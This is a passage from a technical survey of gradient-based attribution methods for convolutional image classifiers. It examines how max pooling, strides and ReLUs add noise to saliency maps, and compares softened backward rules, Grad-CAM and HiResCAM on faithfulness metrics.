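Smoothing removes the regular grid that a strided convolution produces, but it leaves most of the irregular scatter from max pooling. Replacing max pooling with average pooling in VGG16 made the gradient smoother, so taking the maximum is probably a larger source of noise there than skipping positions. In the later layers of a ResNet, skipping positions is enough to produce the checkerboard.

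Whether either lowers faithfulness is a separate question. The best evidence so far on skipping comes from the backward hook, which removed the grid but did not improve the scores overall. No comparable experiment in these studies isolates the effect of the maximum.

Zhang has published trained versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 with the blur, so a test at the input image would not require training new networks. The test could compare saliency with RISE in each network, with and without the blur. If skipping positions lowers saliency's scores, the blur should narrow the gap between saliency and RISE in ResNet50. It should help less in VGG16, because taking the maximum would still scatter the gradient.

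## Changing how max pooling shares out the gradient

An attribution method can keep max pooling in the network but change how the gradient passes back through it, for instance by sharing the gradient among all the values in a window. This leaves the predictions unchanged, which avoids the main problem with replacing max pooling with average pooling. If saliency is unfaithful because the whole gradient goes to the maximum, sharing it should raise faithfulness scores. The scores did rise in the largest experiment of this kind, but the gain seems to come mainly from a change made to the ReLUs at the same time, because nearly all of it remained when the researchers sent almost all of the gradient to the maximum again.

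### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

The best-known early changes to the backward pass concerned ReLUs. Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It runs a network in reverse from a single activation to the image. At a max-pooling layer, it does the same thing as an ordinary backward pass and sends the signal to the recorded position of each maximum, which they call a switch.

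The difference lies in the ReLUs. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient wherever the input to the ReLU was negative. DeconvNet ignores the input and blocks the gradient wherever the gradient itself is negative, because Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed feature maps to be positive like the originals. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both conditions:

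| Input to the ReLU | Incoming gradient | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Striving for Simplicity* is mainly about networks that shrink their maps with strided convolutions alone. On CIFAR-10, one of them had an error rate of 9.08%, against 9.31% for a network of about the same size with max pooling. (Such a pair would suit a test of whether saliency is more faithful without max pooling, but the paper contains no faithfulness scores.)

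In the network without pooling, DeconvNet produced no recognisable pictures from the higher layers. To find out why, the researchers replaced the strides with 2×2 max pooling after training, so that they had switches to record. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. DeconvNet therefore depends on max pooling for information about the particular image, whereas guided backpropagation can get it from the ReLUs.

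### Max pooling in a random network

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested this on an untrained network with an input layer, a layer of 256 random 7×7 filters followed by a ReLU, and a random output layer. For a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while DeconvNet and saliency produced noise. After they added a max-pooling layer, DeconvNet's picture also became recognisable, but the saliency and guided backpropagation pictures looked the same as before.

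A random network cannot tell a cat from a car, so a clear picture of a cat cannot be an explanation of its output. The picture comes from the way the methods add up filters. Let $y$ be a patch of the image and $w$ a random filter whose entries have standard deviation $c$. If filters that don't respond to the patch count as zero, the average filter is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^T y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

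This is the patch, apart from its overall strength. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded, using only positive weights, which reconstructs the image patch by patch. In saliency, the weights have both signs, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Without pooling, DeconvNet also includes the filters that did not respond, which brings the average to zero. With max pooling, it includes only the filters that produced the maxima. After a ReLU the maxima are usually positive, so most of these filters responded.

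Nie and colleagues found that in a trained VGG16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet still partly redraw the image, keeping mainly the patches that pass through the convolutional layers. Choosing a different class hardly changed the pictures from these two methods but changed saliency a great deal, and distances averaged over 10,000 images confirmed this. When the researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, saliency changed significantly, while the other two methods gave almost the same picture. Randomizing the weights of the last, fully connected layers made little difference to guided backpropagation, although those layers turn the features into class scores.

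A map that stays the same when the prediction changes cannot explain the prediction, however clearly it shows the object. Saliency maps looked worst but depended most on the class. Visual quality is therefore a poor way to judge a new pooling rule. If a rule makes maps clearer, it still needs a test of whether they depend on the class.

The random network's saliency map was already noise before the pooling layer was added, so any noise from max pooling would be hard to see. The result therefore doesn't show that max pooling is harmless to saliency. Muzellec and colleagues measured frequencies instead of judging by eye, and found that downsampling layers add high-frequency content in a network with random weights.

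The theory of Nie and colleagues also predicts no change in saliency, but only by assuming that max pooling selects a value exactly when it is positive. This assumption leaves out the effect that the pooling explanation is about, because max pooling passes the gradient to only one value in a window even when several are positive. If the values in a 2×2 window are independent and each is positive half the time, 69% of windows contain at least two positive values.

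### Sharing in proportion to the values

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that pass back portions of the class score, called relevance, instead of derivatives. Each layer divides up the relevance it receives, ideally without changing the total. In the original version, all the relevance at a max-pooling window went to the largest value. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends dividing it in proportion to the values instead:

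$$R_j = \frac{x_j}{\sum_i x_i}\,R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance that arrives at the window, and $R_j$ is the part that goes to the value $x_j$. The rule comes from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which derives it by approximating each layer with a linear function.

Proportional sharing is recommended because it is continuous. In the earlier window with the values 1.00, 0.99, 0.20 and 0.10, the proportional shares are 0.44, 0.43, 0.09 and 0.04. If the 0.99 rises to 1.01, the hard rule moves the entire gradient to the new maximum, while each proportional share changes by less than 0.01.

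In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) applied the same rule to gradients. Their method, Rectified Gradient, blocks the gradient at units where the activation times the gradient falls below a threshold. This leaves rough maps, which they smooth in an appendix by sharing the gradient proportionally at max-pooling layers.

Kim and colleagues tested the methods on a small network with two max-pooling layers. They covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same patch of random pixels. The patch could not help the network classify the images, so an attribution map should give it almost nothing. Rectified Gradient with proportional sharing gave it the least, and ordinary Rectified Gradient and DeepLift also did well. The comparison suggests that sharing helps a little, but only on top of a method that already removes most of the gradient. Kim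 and colleagues did not add the pooling rule to plain saliency, and they give no separate result for it in their tests that remove pixels and retrain the network.

Methods in this family may have the same weakness as guided backpropagation. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) summarises tests in which the maps from several LRP rules did not depend on the weights of the final classification layers. Those tests evaluated whole methods and did not isolate the pooling rule.

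### The softmax rule

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace the hard rule with a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Each position in the window receives the share $p_i$ of the incoming gradient, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how even the shares are. When $\tau$ is near zero, the maximum gets almost all of the gradient. When $\tau$ is very high, all positions get nearly equal shares, as in average pooling. The table compares the rules on the four-value window, and its last row is the cost-sharing rule mentioned earlier.

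| Rule | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proportional | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Cost-sharing | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

At the experiments' temperature of 0.3, the softmax shares are close to the cost-sharing ones. But the softmax shares depend on the differences between values, while the proportional shares depend on their ratios. If all four values were ten times larger, the proportional shares would stay the same and the softmax shares would become 0.58, 0.42, 0 and 0. The right temperature therefore depends on the size of the activations, which can vary between layers. Satkiewicz and colleagues use one temperature for all max-pooling layers and list this as a limitation.

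Earlier uses of the softmax also changed the forward pass. SoftPool, from *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool* (2021), weights each value by its softmax share and outputs the sum. For the four-value window this gives 0.74 instead of 1.00, so the network computes a different function. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) divides relevance in proportion to softmax shares, but in networks that already use soft pooling in the forward pass. Satkiewicz and colleagues leave the forward pass unchanged, so their method works on ordinary trained networks.

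### Results on ResNet50 and VGG11

Satkiewicz and colleagues also changed how the ReLUs pass back the gradient. They multiply it by $\Phi(z/0.6)$ instead of by 0 or 1, where $z$ is the input to the ReLU and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A ReLU with an input of −0.3 passes back 31% of the gradient instead of none, and one with an input of 0.3 passes back 69% instead of all of it.

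They compared these softened gradients with ordinary ones on 1,000 ImageNet images. The networks were ResNet50, VGG11 (a smaller relative of VGG16, here with batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to the ReLUs) and PVT, a vision transformer. Because PVT has no max pooling to soften, only the other two bear on the pooling explanation. They used five main measures:

- Infidelity is the squared error when the map predicts how much the class score falls after random values replace square patches of the image. Lower is better.
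- Focus uses mosaics of several images and measures how much of the attribution falls on those that show the target class.
- Faithfulness Correlation turns patches grey and correlates the fall in the score with the total size of the attributions in them. It is μFidelity with patches instead of scattered pixels.
- Monotonicity Correlation checks whether groups of pixels with larger attributions make the score vary more when random values replace them.
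- Max Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map under slight noise in the image. Lower is better.

The next table gives the results for a single backward pass. The last column comes from an appendix, where the ReLUs stay soft but the pooling temperature drops from 0.3 to 0.01, which makes the pooling rule almost hard.

| Network | Measure | Ordinary gradient | ReLU and pooling soft | ReLU soft, pooling almost hard |
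|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Infidelity | 83.3 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| ResNet50 | Focus | 0.634 | 0.746 | 0.714 |
| ResNet50 | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.241 | 0.389 | 0.388 |
| ResNet50 | Monotonicity Correlation | 0.275 | 0.420 | 0.419 |
| ResNet50 | Max Sensitivity | 0.952 | 0.119 | 0.332 |
| VGG11 | Infidelity | 100.1 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| VGG11 | Focus | 0.544 | 0.614 | 0.596 |
| VGG11 | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.596 |
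| VGG11 | Monotonicity Correlation | 0.316 | 0.375 | 0.399 |
| VGG11 | Max Sensitivity | 0.898 | 0.212 | 0.555 |

Softening both rules improved every measure on both networks and added little computing time. On ResNet50, ten images took 0.097 seconds instead of 0.064, while SmoothGrad took 2.6 seconds.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also softened the gradients inside SmoothGrad, FusionGrad (which adds noise to the weights as well as the image) and a method that repeatedly moves the image along the gradient. Counting the single backward pass, there were 40 comparisons on the two convolutional networks, and 33 showed a clear improvement. The other seven all involved SmoothGrad or FusionGrad and were on the two correlation measures. Softening seems to improve these measures less when a method already averages many gradients.

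The softening results include no insertion-deletion scores, so they cannot be compared directly with FORGrad's. FORGrad left μFidelity almost unchanged, whereas softening clearly raised the patch version of the metric. Using patches may explain part of this difference, because μFidelity is biased towards high frequencies.

### Pooling or ReLU?

The last column of the table suggests that soft pooling contributed little to the gain in faithfulness. With the pooling rule almost hard, ResNet50 kept nearly all of its gain in Faithfulness Correlation, and VGG11 kept 93%. VGG11's Infidelity worsened from 9.1 to 16.3 and then 24.1 as the pooling temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.3 and then 0.5. Sharing the gradient more evenly therefore made the predictions of the score worse, whereas the pooling explanation implies that it should make them better.

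Soft pooling made the maps more stable, as expected from the continuity argument for proportional sharing. On VGG11, Max Sensitivity fell from 0.555 with almost hard pooling to 0.212 with soft pooling. Soft pooling also accounts for about a quarter of the gain in Focus on both networks.

Comparing the two networks leads to a similar conclusion. Softening raised Faithfulness Correlation by 0.15 in both VGG11, which has five max-pooling layers, and ResNet50, which has one. The score rose in ResNet50 even though most of the layers that shrink its maps are strided convolutions, which kept their ordinary backward rule and any checkerboard pattern they produce.

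These results don't rule out an effect of pooling, because Satkiewicz and colleagues never softened the pooling while keeping the ReLUs hard. If the effects of the two changes overlap, softening the pooling alone could achieve much of the gain, and the appendix would not show it. They did lower the ReLU temperature to 0.3, which makes the ReLU rule harder, though still far from fully hard. On ResNet50, Infidelity then rose from 6.0 to 25.5, while Faithfulness Correlation barely changed, from 0.389 to 0.383.

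The missing test would have to account for zeros in the pooling windows, which are common because the max pooling in both networks comes directly after a ReLU. The softmax gives these zeros a share of the gradient, which an ordinary ReLU would then block. In a window with one value of 0.3 and three zeros, that share is 52%. The proportional rule gives zeros nothing, so it is better suited to a test with ordinary ReLUs. Running saliency on VGG11 with the proportional rule and no other change would show how much the hard maximum reduces faithfulness.

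A method can also keep hard pooling and do well on other measures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives backward rules from game theory and keeps the hard rule at max pooling. Its maps were scored on localisation, which measures how much of the attribution lies on the object. They scored 0.685 on VGG16, compared with 0.613 for an established LRP rule, and 0.719 compared with 0.711 on ResNet50. But a map can mark the object without matching what the network uses, and LRP rules did better in tests that removed pixels in order of importance.

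### What Infidelity rewards

Infidelity improved far more than the other measures, by a factor of 14 on ResNet50. The measure compares predicted and actual changes in the score, so it depends on a map's scale. Satkiewicz and colleagues multiply each map by the factor that gives the lowest error, which rules out a more suitable scale as the reason the softened maps do better.

This correction also lets us check how good the predictions are. A map's error can never exceed a blank map's, because the best factor can be zero. The blank map's error is the average squared change in the score, which must therefore be at least 83.3 on ResNet50. The softened map's error is 6.0, so it accounts for at least about 93% of the squared changes, which is surprisingly high for a map with a Faithfulness Correlation of 0.389.

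The two numbers are compatible because Infidelity does not require a map to tell important patches from unimportant ones. Suppose replacing three different patches lowers the score by 8, 10 and 12:

| Prediction before rescaling | After the best rescaling | Infidelity | Correlation with the true changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 2.7 | None |
| −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 100 | 1 |

In this example, a map that predicts the same loss for every patch gets a much better Infidelity score than one that ranks the patches perfectly. The softened maps do more than predict a uniform loss, since their correlations also rose. But part of their large drop in Infidelity could come from predicting more consistently that replacing any patch lowers the network's output. A map that resembled the image would tend to do this, and changing the ReLU rule can produce such maps, as it does in guided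 backpropagation.

Satkiewicz and colleagues partly checked for this by correlating the map for the true class with the map for a random other class. On ResNet50, the average correlation was 0.03 for ordinary gradients and 0.06 for softened ones, so the softened maps do depend on the class. However, positive and negative correlations cancel in the average. The standard deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.42 with softening, so the softened maps for two classes more often resemble each other or each other's negative. They do not report a test with randomised weights.

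The researchers also treat visual quality as important evidence. When they repeatedly changed images along the softened gradient for "ostrich", necks and beaks appeared in photographs without ostriches, while ordinary gradients mostly added noise. Nie and colleagues' experiments give a reason not to rely on such pictures, although these pictures, unlike those from guided backpropagation, change with the target class.

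### Is a softened gradient still an explanation of the network?

A softened gradient is no longer the derivative of the class score. In the four-value window, the softmax rule gives the value 0.20 a share of 0.03, although the derivative of the maximum with respect to that value is zero. The shares are the exact derivative of a different function, the smooth maximum $\tau \log \sum_i \exp(z_i/\tau)$, which would output 1.22 here instead of 1.00. The map may therefore describe a smoother substitute for the network, which is Mehrpanah and colleagues' objection to smoothing.

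Satkiewicz and colleagues reply that the softened rules approximate an average of the ordinary gradient over similar images. If a ReLU's input is normally distributed across these images with mean $z$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the ReLU passes the gradient on for a fraction $\Phi(z/\sigma)$ of them, which is exactly the soft rule. For max pooling, the average gradient at a position is the probability that its value is the largest. The softmax gives these probabilities exactly if the values vary independently with a certain skewed distribution. At a temperature of 0.3, this distribution has a standard deviation of 0.38, which is wide for a window whose values lie between 0.10 and 1.00.

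Removing pixels is a large change, so an average of this kind could predict its effect better than the exact derivative does. The weak point is the assumption of independence, which Satkiewicz and colleagues make but consider less plausible for transformers. It is also doubtful for max pooling, because neighbouring positions in a feature map depend on overlapping parts of the image, and their values tend to rise and fall together. If all four values in the window rise by the same amount, the 1.00 stays the largest, and the true average gives it the whole gradient, as the hard rule does.

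SmoothGrad actually averages over noisy copies of the image, and its results are quite different. On ResNet50, it had an Infidelity of 66.9 and a Faithfulness Correlation of 0.331, compared with 6.0 and 0.389 for the single softened pass, so the softened rule is not just a faster SmoothGrad. It might come closer to an average over similar natural images, which is what Satkiewicz and colleagues have in mind, or it might score well for another reason. For max pooling, one could test this directly by making small, realistic changes to an image, recording how often each position in a window holds the maximum, and comparing those frequencies with the softmax shares.

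## Average pooling and the loss of location in Grad-CAM

Unlike the softened rules for max pooling, average pooling divides the gradient equally among the positions in a window, whatever their values. This leaves little high-frequency noise, but the gradient alone cannot show which positions in the window contained the evidence. In many networks, an attribution method can recover this information exactly from the activations. Location is harder to recover when the method itself averages gradients that differ between positions, as the widely used Grad-CAM does.

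### Global average pooling and one linear layer

Global average pooling is the extreme case, because it replaces each whole feature map with its mean. ResNets usually end this way, with a single linear layer after the pooling that computes the class scores. If the last convolutional layer produces feature maps $A^k$ with $Z$ positions each, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

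Each activation enters the score once, multiplied by $w_k^c/Z$, so

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The right side does not contain $i$ or $j$, so the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map. It is also the same for every image, because the weights are fixed after training. Moving a dog from the left to the right of a photograph therefore changes the activations at this layer but not the gradient.

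Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the activations to locate the evidence. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. It splits the class score exactly among the positions of the last feature maps, except for the bias $b_c$, which is the same for every image. Setting any group of positions to zero in all these feature maps therefore lowers the score by the sum of their values in $M_c$, divided by $Z$. No set of attribution scores could predict the effect of every removal in this way for the max-pooling window with two nearly equal values. The result does not extend to removing pixels, which changes the activations in ways that CAM does not describe.

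The gradient starts out uniform in these networks, but the saliency map at the image is not uniform. Convolutions and average pooling are linear, so a network with only these layers would have the same gradient for every image. Any information in a saliency map about where an object is in a particular image must therefore come from nonlinear layers, such as ReLUs and max pooling. Replacing max pooling with average pooling removes some noise, but it also removes one source of this information.

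The choice of pooling also affects what a network learns. Zhou and colleagues trained versions of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, with global average pooling and with global max pooling. Classification error was similar, at 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling. Localisation error, which also counts failures to locate the object with a box, was 56.4% with average pooling and 57.8% with max pooling. Zhou and colleagues had expected a difference because a network can raise an average by responding to every part of an object, while a maximum depends only on the strongest response. Unlike the swaps in ResNet50 and VGG16, this comparison trained each network with the pooling layer being tested. But it covers only the last pooling layer and measures localisation, not faithfulness.

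### Grad-CAM on the same architecture

CAM requires global average pooling followed by one linear layer, which rules out networks such as VGG16, with its three fully connected layers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by replacing the weights of the linear layer with averaged gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

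Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero with a ReLU, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Without the ReLU, the localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, averaging the gradients loses nothing. Every gradient in feature map $k$ equals $w_k^c/Z$, so their mean is also $w_k^c/Z$, and

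$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k = \frac{1}{Z} M_c$$

Rescaling the map for display removes the factor $1/Z$, so Grad-CAM at the last feature maps of a standard ResNet50 differs from CAM only in the ReLU.

Global average pooling averages each feature map's activations in the forward pass, so the gradient is the same at every location in the map. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over locations after the backward pass, whether or not the network uses global average pooling. This is harmless if the gradient is already the same at every location, but if it varies, the resulting heatmap can be misleading.

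### A 2×2 example with a flattened final layer

Some networks flatten the last feature maps into one long list, so that the linear layer has a separate weight for every position. The gradient at each position is then the weight of that position, and Grad-CAM mixes weights that the network keeps apart. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead:

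$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k$$

HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels. If the flattened layer computes $S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j,k} w_{ijk}^c A_{ij}^k$, the gradient is $w_{ijk}^c$, and the values of its map $H_c$ add up to $S_c - b_c$. HiResCAM therefore splits the score exactly, as CAM does, but does not need global average pooling. In a network that has it, the two methods give the same map.

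The table compares three small networks with the same feature map, which has 2 and 4 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The biases are zero, and each list runs from top left to bottom right. Network A has global average pooling and a final weight of 4, so each position has an effective weight of 1.

| Network | Weights by position | HiResCAM | Score | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, global average pooling | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 1, 0 | 7 | 2, 4, 1, 0 |
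| B, flattened | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 6, 0, 1, 0 | 7 | 2, 4, 1, 0 |
| C, flattened | 3, 0, −2, −5 | 6, 0, −2, 0 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Networks A and B have the same score and the same Grad-CAM map, but their scores depend on different positions. In B, the top right position has a weight of 0, so it cannot affect the score, yet Grad-CAM marks it as the most important. The average weight is 1, so the map equals the activations.

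In C, the top left position contributes 6 to the score, but the Grad-CAM map does not show it. The average weight is −1, so the whole map is zero or negative before the ReLU and zero after it. The weight of −5 pulls the average below zero, but its position has an activation of 0, so it did not affect the score for this image.

Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, whose errors can partly cancel or add up. HiResCAM's guarantee holds only for the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. In VGG16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to mark only positions that the network used.

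VGG16 also has a max-pooling layer between its last feature maps and the score. This layer passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each pooling window, so the gradient is zero at the other positions. HiResCAM keeps this pattern, although summing over many feature maps fills some of the gaps. Grad-CAM removes the pattern by averaging the gradient over each feature map, so a smooth Grad-CAM map is no evidence that the gradient behind it was smooth.

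### Differences in trained networks

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They had to modify ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 because both normally end in global average pooling, which would have made the two methods' maps identical. They replaced the pooling with an extra convolutional layer and one fully connected layer with a weight for each position.

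An experiment measured the distance between each map and the positions the network had used. The distance was always zero for HiResCAM. For Grad-CAM on the modified ResNet-34, it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. The true positions were calculated with the same formula as HiResCAM, so these figures show only how far Grad-CAM is from HiResCAM. The experiment shows that the two methods differ in trained networks, but the evidence that HiResCAM is right about this layer comes from the proof.

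Grad-CAM matched object outlines slightly better than HiResCAM. The average overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the modified ResNet-34, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the modified DenseNet-121. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a test of explanations because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map should then mark the tracks.

Online workers also compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM map as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14%. For potted plants the result was reversed, at 22% and 68%. Averaging gradients can therefore make a map look better to people while making it less faithful to what the final layer computes.

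This could matter in medicine. In two examples from chest scans, HiResCAM indicated that a network had used the lungs to detect lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. Each comparison used the same network and scan for both methods.

A network that cannot use part of the image makes it possible to test Grad-CAM without treating HiResCAM as the standard. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG16 with the weights for the lower part of its last feature maps fixed at zero, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

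They gave the network 200 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. They measured a map's strength as the square root of the sum of its squared values, then calculated the hidden part's strength as a share of the whole map's. This share was about 22% for Grad-CAM and 0% for HiResCAM. It would be 49% for a uniform map, so Grad-CAM put more weight on the visible part than a uniform map would, but it also highlighted pixels that could not have affected the network's output.

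Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM has this fault in a small untrained network with more than 20 filters. Grad-CAM's expected value in the hidden half is positive wherever the image is not blank. This is partly because the weighted sum of the feature maps is negative as often as positive when the weights are random, and its ReLU sets only the negative values to zero.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, separate the network's averaging from Grad-CAM's more clearly. They arrange four photographs in a grid and compute each class score by averaging over only one quarter of the last feature maps. The gradient of the score is therefore constant in that quarter and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the whole grid and applies the resulting weight everywhere. When two quarters showed the same class, Grad-CAM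 marked both, although only one could affect the score. Its averaging had discarded the location of the relevant quarter, which the network's own averaging had preserved.

### Enlarging the map to the size of the image

Even an exact map of the last layer is coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last feature maps are 14 positions wide in VGG16 and 7 in ResNet50, so neighbouring positions are 16 and 32 pixels apart, respectively. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this coarseness is a reason Grad-CAM missed thin objects such as bicycles when they used it to outline objects.

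Enlarging the map also assigns each position's value to the patch directly beneath it, although the convolutions combine information from a much larger area. In the test with the hidden part of the image, this made HiResCAM's enlarged map zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% was hidden. More than a third of the image could therefore affect the score but received no attribution. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in the last feature maps, not to pixels.

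### Results on removal tests

Some evidence for Grad-CAM comes from tests that alter the image. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found a low rank correlation of 0.254, compared with even lower correlations of 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM and CAM could score differently despite the proof that they are equivalent, because CAM required a modified network.

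In Herdt and colleagues' comparison on ResNet50, Grad-CAM matched Integrated Gradients on the insertion test but did much worse on the deletion test. The smoothness of Grad-CAM maps may explain part of the gap, since random smooth maps also did worse on deletion than scattered ones.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) introduces a method that produces finer maps by carrying attributions back through the convolutional layers. On a set of bird photographs, the method had a better deletion score than the best competing method (0.164 against 0.409) and a higher insertion score. The two methods differ in more than resolution, so the comparison does not show how much the coarse maps worsen the scores.

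A broad map can be an advantage if the network uses broad evidence. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that produced more compact maps of the fingers:

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion-deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 0.807 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 0.664 |
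| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | 0.394 |

The proposed explanation is that this network uses the whole hand and some of its surroundings, which the compact maps leave out. The scores are comparable only within the study, since random maps reached 0.394 here but scored close to zero on ResNet50 in the FORGrad experiments.

Grad-CAM did poorly on images of semiconductor wafers in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026). Its deletion scores, where lower is better, were between 0.432 and 0.525 on three networks. RISE scored about 0.1 on the same networks, so the problem lay with Grad-CAM. The images were 64 pixels wide, and the last feature map in one network had 2×2 positions, so four numbers determined the order in which all 4,096 pixels were deleted. The other two networks were a ResNet and a DenseNet, which normally end in global average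 pooling. Averaging the gradient at their last feature maps should therefore lose no location information, so coarse maps are a more likely cause than averaging.

These results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. When Jia and colleagues used blur instead of zeros, the order of the network families reversed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, Grad-CAM had the best overall deletion and insertion scores among class-specific maps, but whether it ranked above an attention-based method on deletion depended on the replacement. Among maps not tied to a class, HiResCAM scored best on insertion and another method scored best on deletion.

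Better classifiers do not necessarily have more faithful Grad-CAM maps. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, tested 90 saved versions of VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. Faithfulness Correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any architecture. Slight noise in the image changed the maps most in VGG16 and least in ConvNeXt. VGG16's maps may have changed most because its gradient passes through several fully connected layers with ReLUs, which makes its Grad-CAM weights depend on the image. ResNet50's Grad-CAM weights are the fixed weights of its last layer.

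The same difference affects saturation, the problem Integrated Gradients was designed to handle. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) addresses saturation by averaging gradients along paths from many reference images. Saturation can occur in VGG16, but not at the last feature maps of a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, because the gradient there is always $w_k^c/Z$.

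Comparisons between Grad-CAM and saliency usually involve different layers as well as different methods. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which Rao and colleagues consider a much easier task than explaining the whole network. When they applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at that layer, both located objects about as well as Grad-CAM. This is expected in a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, where all three methods give the same map before the ReLU if Integrated Gradients starts from zero. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over saliency may therefore come from stopping the backward pass before it reaches the earlier pooling and strided layers. Its good scores are not evidence that average pooling in those layers would make saliency more faithful.

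## ReLU, batch normalisation and initial weights as other causes of noise

In the early layers of a convolutional network, most convolutions feed a ReLU, many networks apply batch normalisation in between, and nearly every weight starts as a random number. Any of these, like pooling and strides, could make the gradient noisier, so Grad-CAM's advantage from stopping the backward pass early need not come from avoiding pooling. Researchers suspected ReLU years before Muzellec and colleagues named max pooling as the primary source of the noise.

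### The hypotheses of 2019

Kim and colleagues collected three existing explanations for the noise and added their own. Smilkov and colleagues had suggested that the scattered pixels in the maps might really matter to the network. The second explanation was that ReLU and max pooling make the network piecewise linear, so its derivative makes meaningless jumps between neighbouring pieces. The third was saturation, which better explains why maps miss important features than why they are noisy.

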